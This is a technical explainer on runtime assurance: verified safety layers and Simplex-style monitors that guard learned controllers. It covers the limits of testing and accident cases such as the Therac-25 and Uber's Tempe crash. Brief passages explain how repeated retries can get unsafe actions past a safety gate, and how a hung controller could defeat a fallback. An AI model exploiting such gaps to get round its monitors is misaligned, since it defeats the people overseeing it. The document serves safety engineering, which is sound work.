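# Runtime assurance: learned controllers under designed safety layers

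## What runtime assurance is and why testing alone is not enough

Runtime assurance is a way of operating a machine whose main controller nobody can fully verify. That controller, often a trained neural network, runs the machine most of the time, while a simpler, separately verified safety layer checks its commands and overrides them when needed. Engineers have built versions of it, under many names, into aircraft, cars, robot arms and walking robots.

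In a car, for example, sensors measure the speed and the distance to whatever is ahead. The learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a written design, proposes a command, such as to keep accelerating. The safety layer receives the measurements and the proposal, then sends a command to the pedals. This may be the proposed command or a different one, such as full braking. The car moves, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. The controller can also be a person, as in the F-16 system that pulls a diving jet up when its pilot has passed out.

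The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the safety layer two aims. The first is to keep the system within its safety rules, and the second, which has lower priority, is to stay as close as possible to the controller's commands. Without the second aim, the safety layer could meet the first trivially, for example by preventing a car from ever moving so that it never hits anything.

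A typical safety layer contains a monitor that checks whether the current state or proposed command is safe, a simple fallback controller that can bring the system to safety by itself, and logic for switching to the fallback. Some layers adjust the command instead of switching. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, includes a backup and a condition for switching to it in its definition of runtime assurance, so an alarm alone does not qualify.

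Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers do not have to verify the learned controller, though they must verify everything in the safety layer. Verification here means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those are the right requirements, and assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will work as intended. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, even with a safety layer. A controller that triggers the fallback every hour gives the fallback far more chances to fail than one that triggers it once a year.

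### Constraint set, safe set and invariance

To verify a safety layer, engineers first need an exact meaning for "safe". They start from rules about the state of the system and write each as a quantity that must not fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, the quantity is their distance minus 30. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment:

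C = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i }

Here x is the state (positions, speeds and so on) and φᵢ(x) is the quantity for rule i.

Staying in the constraint set right now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has broken no rule, but no braking will save it. The safe set leaves such states out. It contains only the states from which the system can still keep the rules for all future time. For a car heading straight at a wall, at distance d and speed v, with brakes that can slow it at rate a, the condition is

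v² ≤ 2ad

A car braking at 1 g, roughly the limit for ordinary tyres, needs about 330 feet to stop from 100 miles per hour. At two feet from the wall, its highest safe speed is under 8 miles per hour.

The property engineers then try to prove is invariance. A set S is invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside it never leaves:

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

If full braking keeps the car inside the safe set, the monitor only has to check each cycle whether the proposed command would carry the car out of the set before the brakes could act. If it would, the safety layer brakes. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works.

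The proof still depends on the brakes and the road, though. Ice lowers a, which shrinks the true safe set, so a guarantee worked out for dry tarmac no longer holds. For complicated systems, engineers can rarely compute the largest safe set, so they use a smaller one, and the layer will sometimes step in when the controller's command was safe.

### The arithmetic of testing

Testing alone is not enough to justify trusting a learned controller when the tolerable failure rate is very low, though it is a sensible plan for many products.

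The best-known target comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Its guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), says that each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe must have a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour, and that no single failure may cause it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from dividing an allowed rate of one accident per 10 million hours among about 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

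The same paper contains the central argument about testing. Suppose a system fails at some constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about what that rate is. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run through testing without failure has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure, and that chance falls quickly for longer periods.

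| Failure-free hours on test | Chance of the same again | Chance of a further billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

Rushby estimates in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that about 100,000 hours of testing is feasible for an aircraft, which corresponds to the second row. The last row would take about 114,000 years of nonstop testing, or 114 years with a thousand copies running at once.

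Fixing faults found in testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used records from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 within six fixes. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that reaching a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take 23 fixes, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

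This is an optimistic view of testing because it assumes that test conditions match real use, that someone can always tell a right output from a wrong one, and that the future resembles the past.

### How aircraft pass, and why a trained network cannot pass the same way

Airliners do get certified, and their record suggests that the process works. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and accepts disciplined control of how a manufacturer specifies, designs and checks them. The extra ingredient is a reason to believe that the design contains no faults at all. Rushby gives the formula. Let p be the probability that the design is free of faults, and q the chance per hour that a faulty design fails. The chance of n hours without failure is then

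p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays constant. A high p, justified by careful examination of the design, therefore supports the prediction over periods too long to test.

Testing is still useful, and the same number of test hours supports more hours of operation when p is high. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that an assessor who is 95 percent confident in a design can treat n failure-free hours as support for about 10n more. A new aircraft type starts with few copies, so its maker might need confidence in only 100,000 hours for the first year, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. Failure-free operation in the first year then supports the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the safety researcher Philip Koopman's point that early passengers carry more of the risk under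 this scheme.

An assessor has very little from which to estimate p for a trained network. For conventional software, engineers write down requirements, derive a specification from them, and check the code against it. For a network, the closest thing to requirements is a set of training examples, and the closest thing to a design is a set of weights, often millions or billions of numbers, that training adjusted until the results were good. People hope that a network that handles its training examples will also handle similar cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this. For example, small stickers on a traffic sign can make an image classifier misread it. Researchers have begun to match groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 revision, judged this work to be well short of the understanding that assurance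 needs.

That judgement is too broad for small networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite proofs about networks of the size used for control and perception, including a study that verified safety properties of a trained emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car. Such proofs cover a stated range of inputs and depend on an accurate model of the system. For large foundation models (general models trained on broad data, such as language models), they see severe problems with scale and with specifying what the proof should prove. They recommend placing a monitor and a verified fallback at a boundary around the foundation model.

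### Guarding the component or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a choice between two perspectives. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to assure the AI component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. In the "dependability" perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers assume that the component will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems that limit the damage. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a design's place on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the AI component behaving well, which at the pure dependability end is not at all. Engineers treated bought-in software of unknown quality in much the same way long before neural networks became common.

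Guarding is easier because checking is usually easier than doing. In Rushby's example, a lane-keeping controller has to find the lane, while its monitor only has to check that no obstacle or oncoming vehicle is in the way. The monitor also has explicit requirements, so ordinary assurance methods apply to it. The best case in Bloomfield and Rushby is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when it is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because its monitor needs the locations of pedestrians, and the systems that can provide them are largely learned. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such cases need some of both perspectives.

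When a safety gate works, the safety argument applies to the gate and is separate from the controller behind it, so a developer can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) extends this idea to general-purpose controllers, which a separate mechanism can restrict to a narrower, validated range of behaviour.

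Separation works, however, only if the controller has no route to the motors that bypasses the gate. A less obvious condition is that every action the gate would admit must be safe, which a good record on single proposals does not ensure. Wan and colleagues consider a gate with a 5 percent chance of wrongly admitting any given unsafe action. Suppose every available action is unsafe, the gate's errors are independent, and the controller tries another action after each rejection. The chance that an unsafe action gets through is 40 percent within ten tries and 92 percent within fifty. This can happen without a malicious controller, because many planners routinely retry.

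### The independence principle

The case for guarding also depends on the safety layer failing independently of the learned controller. An accident then requires two unrelated failures at once, and two modest failure rates, each of which testing could perhaps confirm, combine into a very small one. Without independence, a single fault, misleading input or mistaken assumption can defeat both together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the second layer may add little protection. Separate hardware and separate programmers do not guarantee independence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate it by testing, for much the same reason that testing cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. They see no strong grounds for assuming it either, because some situations are hard, and a situation that confuses one system is more likely than most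 to confuse the other.

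## Therac-25 and other cases where an independent safeguard was removed

Independence is hard to prove by testing, but a few accidents show what can happen when engineers remove an independent safeguard. The best documented involve the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. In a later case, an automated car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

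### What the Therac-25 handed to software

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier worked with a French company, CGR, on the Therac-20, an older accelerator with a minicomputer added for convenience. Its hardware could run without the computer and had its own mechanical interlocks, which stop the beam from starting when something is out of place, and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards. One program set up the machine, checked most of the setup and turned on the beam. A single programmer wrote it over several years, starting from the software of an earlier model.

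The checks mattered because the great danger was the machine firing its stronger beam with the wrong equipment in front of it. To treat shallow tissue, the machine used a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To treat deeper tissue, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-ray beam and absorbed much of it. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. In a third position, it held only a mirror, which the operator used to line up the patient with ordinary light. The beam should never fire in that position.

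A typical treatment dose is around 200 rads. The estimates for the six accidents are far higher:

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer that November | Probably software |
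| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Surgery, minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, then death after five months | Editing fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Death after three weeks | Editing fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died in April of complications | Counter fault |

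### The editing fault

The Tyler overdoses came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of processes that run side by side. It unfolded like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, out of habit, when the prescription called for "e" for electrons. She then moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen, and the program marked data entry as complete.
2. One routine read the entry, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
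3. Within those 8 seconds the operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The routine should have noticed the edit. But it looked for edits only while a particular flag was on, and a subroutine switched that flag off after the first of several magnets.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, used the corrected entry to put the turntable in the electron position.
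6. With the magnets set, the first routine saw that data entry was complete and moved on without reading the entry again.

The screen and the turntable now matched the prescription, but the beam was still set for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a software check that would have caught the mismatch.

The strong beam overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so the console showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54". In March the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a harmless stoppage, and the machine fired the beam at the patient again. After the April overdose she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault. AECL's engineer could not do so until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

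### The counter that rolled over

The January 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The software contained a check on the turntable, but a fault disabled that check.

Before each treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready, adding 1 to a counter on every pass. A second routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero, since zero meant that no check was necessary. But the counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

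The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to line up the patient, and gave the command to move it back just when the counter was at zero. The program recorded no fault and fired the full 25-million-electronvolt beam with no target and no magnets to spread it. AECL fixed this by setting the counter to a constant non-zero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

An independent turntable sensor that could block the beam would have stopped this. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate position sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock that November. AECL did not fit one at the time, and four more overdoses followed the consultant's report. The two at Tyler show that what a safeguard measures matters as well as its independence. A position sensor probably would not have prevented them, because the turntable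 was where the screen said it should be. Preventing them required a check on the beam itself, such as the hardware circuit that AECL later added to cut the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from a Therac-20 that a radiation therapy school at the University of Chicago used for teaching. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler deaths, the physicist there, Frank Borger, found that certain unusual ways of editing the treatment data blew the fuses, and that the cause was the same bug as in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

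This comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the two machines differed in other ways, and Borger's match concerns the editing fault, not the counter. Still, the protective circuits acted at the moment the fault occurred, so it is hard to attribute the difference to anything else.

The Therac-20's fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, but until then nobody there had traced the problem to the software. By protecting patients, the hardware had hidden the bug. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) concludes that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a good record in one machine doesn't carry over to another. An engineer who wants to remove a safety layer because the controller "never fails" should first find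 out how often the layer has intervened.

### What the maker's numbers left out

AECL had done a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the computer selecting the wrong mode, with no justification for either.

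These figures apparently covered only hardware faults and random disturbances, such as alpha particles striking the computer. The analysis excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even 2,700 hours without a failure would give only a 50% chance of another 2,700 hours without one.

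AECL may have done more direct harm with a second number. After the Hamilton overdose, it suspected a faulty turntable switch but could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff looked into possible causes, including her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later cited AECL's figure as one reason the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

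Leveson is sceptical of such numbers generally. In every software-related accident Leveson had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. This sample contains only accidents, so it can't show how often such assessments are right. But it is good evidence that a very small calculated probability is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, particularly when the calculation leaves out software faults.

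### Emergency braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

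Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the label changed, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to let the human operator take over. The concern about false alarms was real, since some protective systems have caused accidents. But the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up only about a second before the crash. After the one-second delay, the system still did not brake hard, because its design allowed hard braking only to prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

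Volvo later simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo rated its pedestrian braking. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. The same model of car, travelling at the same speed, either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

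The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the disabled automatic braking, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It found separately that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. That left one person as the main safeguard in an emergency, in a job that the NTSB says humans do very poorly.

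The technical conflict was solvable. By the time Uber resumed road tests nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking took priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

### How far these cases reach

The Therac-25 had no learned controller. A person wrote its software by hand, including the turntable check that failed, so the case supports separate safeguards but is not evidence for preferring designed software to learned software. The Tempe crash is somewhat more relevant to learned controllers because automated driving relies partly on machine learning, but much of what went wrong there followed from rules that people had chosen, such as the one-second delay and the discarded tracking history.

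The cases also can't be used to estimate a failure rate or how much protection an independent safeguard provides. They are known because people died, while similar systems that ran for years without a safeguard and had no accidents are not investigated. Eleven Therac-25s were in service, and the one at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident.

Leveson and Turner also note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from wrong or incomplete requirements. The Tempe crash fits that pattern, because the car held back its brakes as its design specified. A runtime safety layer can likewise meet all its requirements and still fail because nobody considered a case such as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

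Both works attribute the Therac-25 accidents to more than one missing interlock. Besides the removal of hardware protection, Leveson and Turner blame poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and management's lack of a procedure for following up reports of injuries. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so little is known about how AECL developed the software or controlled its quality. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and clinics learned of each other's accidents mostly by word of mouth. After the first Tyler overdose, Hager asked AECL whether the machine had overexposed anyone else. By his account, AECL staff said they knew of no such case, although the company had sent an engineer to investigate the Hamilton injury the previous summer. The clinic put the machine back into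 service on 7 April 1986, and the second Tyler overdose followed four days later.

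## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified fallback controller

Simplex is a safety layer that switches between two complete controllers, one unverified and the other a verified fallback. The fallback takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover. The design is about three decades old and still current. Zheng and colleagues recommend placing a monitor and a fallback around foundation models, which together form a Simplex architecture.

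### From software upgrades to unverified controllers

Simplex was originally meant to let factories and defence systems change their control software while it ran, a purpose unrelated to neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department that improved a production process on a pilot plant with only minor software changes. The factory never adopted the improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

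Many critical systems ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority, but this did not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the others outvoted the new version and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. Their solution was to monitor the controlled machine instead of comparing the programs' outputs, and to leave a new program in charge as long as the machine stayed within stated limits. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control software during the demonstration and add any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse.

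Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, examined the control problems that such switching raises, and applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films during chip manufacture. Lui Sha then made a more general case for it in 2001. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the reliability model behind that case. Complex software has more bugs, effort removes them, and budgets are limited, so over a fixed period

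reliability = e^(−C/E)

where C is the complexity of the program and E the effort spent on it. Suppose a team has 10 units of effort for a task of complexity 1. The model then gives these results:

| How the team spends its effort | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% |
| Three versions and a majority vote | 83.3% |
| Two equally complex versions and a perfect check | 96.7% |
| One complex version, one a tenth as complex, and a perfect check | 99.6% |

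Three versions do worse than one here because each gets only a third of the effort. Most of the gain in the last row comes from the second version being simple. The figures assume that the versions fail independently and, in the last two rows, that the check is always correct. Sha conceded that both conditions are hard to achieve in practice, so the model is more useful as an argument for a simple fallback than as a way to predict failure rates.

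*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the architecture with a simple example, sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, while a small verified program prevents it from changing the items and checks that they are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of a program.

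A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha points out that the monitor only has to establish that the fallback could still handle the state the command leads to. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

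### One control cycle

Hobbs and colleagues write the basic algorithm in a few lines. In each cycle:

1. The sensors measure the state of the machine.
2. The learned controller computes a command from that state, and the fallback computes its own.
3. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state one cycle later if the learned controller's command goes through. If the model allows for a range of outcomes, the monitor considers the worst of them.
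4. If the predicted state is inside the safe set, the switch passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's.

The safe set in step 4 depends on the fallback. If the fallback can only brake, the set excludes any state from which braking would not prevent a crash, even if swerving would. A more capable fallback is harder to verify, but it can recover from more states and therefore lets the learned controller operate in more of them.

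*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to make the prediction. If the machine always responds to a command in the same way, the monitor can simulate one cycle. If the machine is less predictable, the monitor can compute every state it might reach and check them all. The third method needs less computation and ignores the command. Engineers shrink the safe set by the greatest distance the state could move in one cycle, and the fallback takes over whenever the machine is outside this smaller set. This causes more false interventions, because the fallback takes over near the edge of the original set even when the learned controller was about to turn back.

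### Finding the safe set for a linear system

For a linear system, engineers can compute a safe set with standard software. Let x be the machine's deviation from its desired operating point, and suppose that the state changes from one cycle to the next by

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ

where u is the command and A and B are known matrices. A simple fallback sets u = −Kx, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. Under the fallback, then, the next state is (A − BK)x.

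Engineers now look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every cycle of the fallback. Energy plays this role for a swinging pendulum with friction. The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx for some matrix P, and the requirement on P is

(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) < (1 − α)P

in the matrix sense: the right side minus the left side is positive definite. If P satisfies this, V falls by at least a fraction α in every cycle. A state with V(x) ≤ c therefore leads to another state with V(x) ≤ c, so the set of all such states is invariant under the fallback. With two state variables the set is an ellipse, and with more it is an ellipsoid.

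The ellipsoid also has to fit inside the constraint set. Suppose that each safety rule has the form aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, such as a limit on engine speed. The largest value that aᵢᵀx takes anywhere in the ellipsoid is √(c·aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ), so the largest c that respects every rule is

c = minᵢ 1/(aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ)

Limits on the motors or brakes are handled the same way, because the fallback's command −Kx is linear in x. Many matrices P meet the requirement, so the software searches for the one that gives the largest ellipsoid. This is a linear matrix inequality problem, and there are fast methods for solving it.

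The value of α determines how quickly the fallback brings the machine back. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, use this relationship to design fallbacks that recover by a deadline, since a guarantee of eventual recovery may be too weak. V grows with the square of the deviation, so to cut a deviation to 2 percent of its size within 50 cycles, for example, V must fall by about 14.5 percent per cycle.

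### When the system is not linear

Most real machines are approximately linear only near their operating point. Chemical plants often have no precise model, and Foo notes that engineers there may have to find the region by experiment.

Barrier-based Simplex is a version for nonlinear systems and for systems that jump between modes. Its safe set comes from a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. The fallback provably never drives this function across zero. The design derives the switching rule from the certificate automatically. The rule uses a Taylor expansion to estimate the function's next value from its present value and rates of change, so the check in each cycle takes little computation. Its developers tested the design on a detailed simulation of microgrids, which are small local power networks, with neural networks as the main controllers.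 The system stayed safe even under adversarial attacks on the neural networks' inputs, as the theory predicts, because the safety proof doesn't depend on the learned controller. The developers also judged the switching rules not overly cautious.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) argues that many papers skip the hard part by assuming a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, without which there is no safety guarantee. Verification methods also round in the cautious direction at every step, and these errors add up, so the region proven safe can be much smaller than the region that is actually safe. Sha argued in 2001 that a fallback built for stability generally has a larger safe region than the high-performance controller and so won't restrict it. That may be true of the actual safe region but not of the part engineers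 can prove safe.

Maderbacher and colleagues respond by enlarging the proven region during operation. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes control, and the software tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from the state the command would have led to. If it succeeds, it adds that state and those that follow from it to the region, so the monitor won't reject the same command again in the same situation. If it fails, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the proven region. They used this method to drive a simulated car around a race track. Other designs, such as Black-Box Simplex, check the fallback again in every cycle, and some correct the command instead of replacing it.

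### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Let F(x, u) be the state one cycle after state x if the machine receives command u, and let u_b(x) be the fallback's command. The theorem needs a set S that lies inside the constraint set and is invariant under the fallback:

x ∈ S ⇒ F(x, u_b(x)) ∈ S

If the machine starts in S and the switch accepts a command u only when F(x, u) is in S, the machine is in S at every later check, whatever the learned controller outputs.

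The proof has two cases. If the switch accepts the learned controller's command, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the switch rejects it, the fallback acts, and the next state is in S because S is invariant under the fallback. The same argument applies to every later cycle.

The assumptions need more attention than the proof. F must describe the real machine, or the monitor must work with a range of outcomes that includes the real one. The measured state must be correct. The machine must start inside S, so the theorem doesn't cover a car whose safety layer turns on when the car is already too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. The theorem also covers only the moments when the monitor checks, so designers have to show separately that the machine can't break a rule between checks. Sha also requires that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt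 the fallback or the switch, and that the fallback always runs on time. Otherwise, a learned controller that hangs and uses up all the processor's time could defeat the safety layer without issuing a bad command.

Designers usually switch at the edge of a smaller set inside S, which leaves a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback that returns the machine from the buffer to the smaller set, so that it recovers from a gust of wind or a small modelling error. If both sets are ellipsoids defined by the same Lyapunov function V, the fallback does this automatically, because it lowers V in every cycle.

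### A car approaching a wall

A car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The monitor has to allow for the learned controller accelerating at up to 3 m/s² between checks.

In the next 0.1 seconds the car could travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 41.2 metres. The monitor can therefore accept the acceleration only if the gap to the wall is at least 43.2 metres. At any smaller gap the fallback must brake immediately. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, and the other 3.2 metres are needed because the car could accelerate for 0.1 seconds before the next check.

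That price rises quickly if the monitor is slow:

| Time between checks | Braking the monitor assumes | Distance before braking starts | Distance to stop | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 41.2 m | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 10.4 m | 46.2 m | 56.6 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 21.5 m | 52.9 m | 74.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 2.0 m | 51.5 m | 53.5 m |

Now suppose that worn brakes or a wet road allow braking at only 4 m/s², while the monitor still assumes 5. At a gap of 43.2 metres, the monitor accepts the acceleration. At the next check, the car is 41.2 metres from the wall at 20.3 m/s, and the fallback brakes fully. The car needs 51.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at √(20.3² − 2 × 4 × 41.2) ≈ 9 m/s, or about 20 mph.

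Every part worked as specified. The sensor readings were correct, the monitor calculated correctly, and the fallback braked at the right moment for the car in the model. The theorem is still true of that car. Separate hardware or a second copy of the monitor would not have helped, because both copies would use the same value of 5.

Designers can protect against this by assuming weaker brakes, as in the last row of the table. The fallback then takes over about 10 metres earlier, even on dry days with good brakes, when most of those interventions are unnecessary. Alternatively, the design can respond to the change. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha extended Simplex in *RSimplex* because a physical failure can change the system's behaviour so much that the original design no longer works.

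### When the learned controller gets control back

In the original Simplex, the switch kept a rejected controller off until a person turned it back on, as Phan and colleagues describe. That suits a software upgrade, since a new version with a bug should stay off until somebody fixes it, but it suits a learned controller less well. A delivery robot that made one poor choice near a wall would spend the rest of the day under a fallback that may only be able to stop.

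Returning control as soon as the monitor would accept the learned controller's command can instead cause rapid switching. For example, when a car follows another too closely, the fallback brakes and the gap opens. The learned controller then regains control and speeds up, the gap closes, and the fallback brakes again. This cycle could repeat several times a second. The theorem still holds, because the monitor checks every command regardless of which controller was active before. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out the actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

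The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Phan and colleagues use two versions. In one, the monitor simulates the learned controller several cycles ahead and returns control only if no new switch would occur in that time. In the other, the machine must first move a set distance away from the switching boundary.

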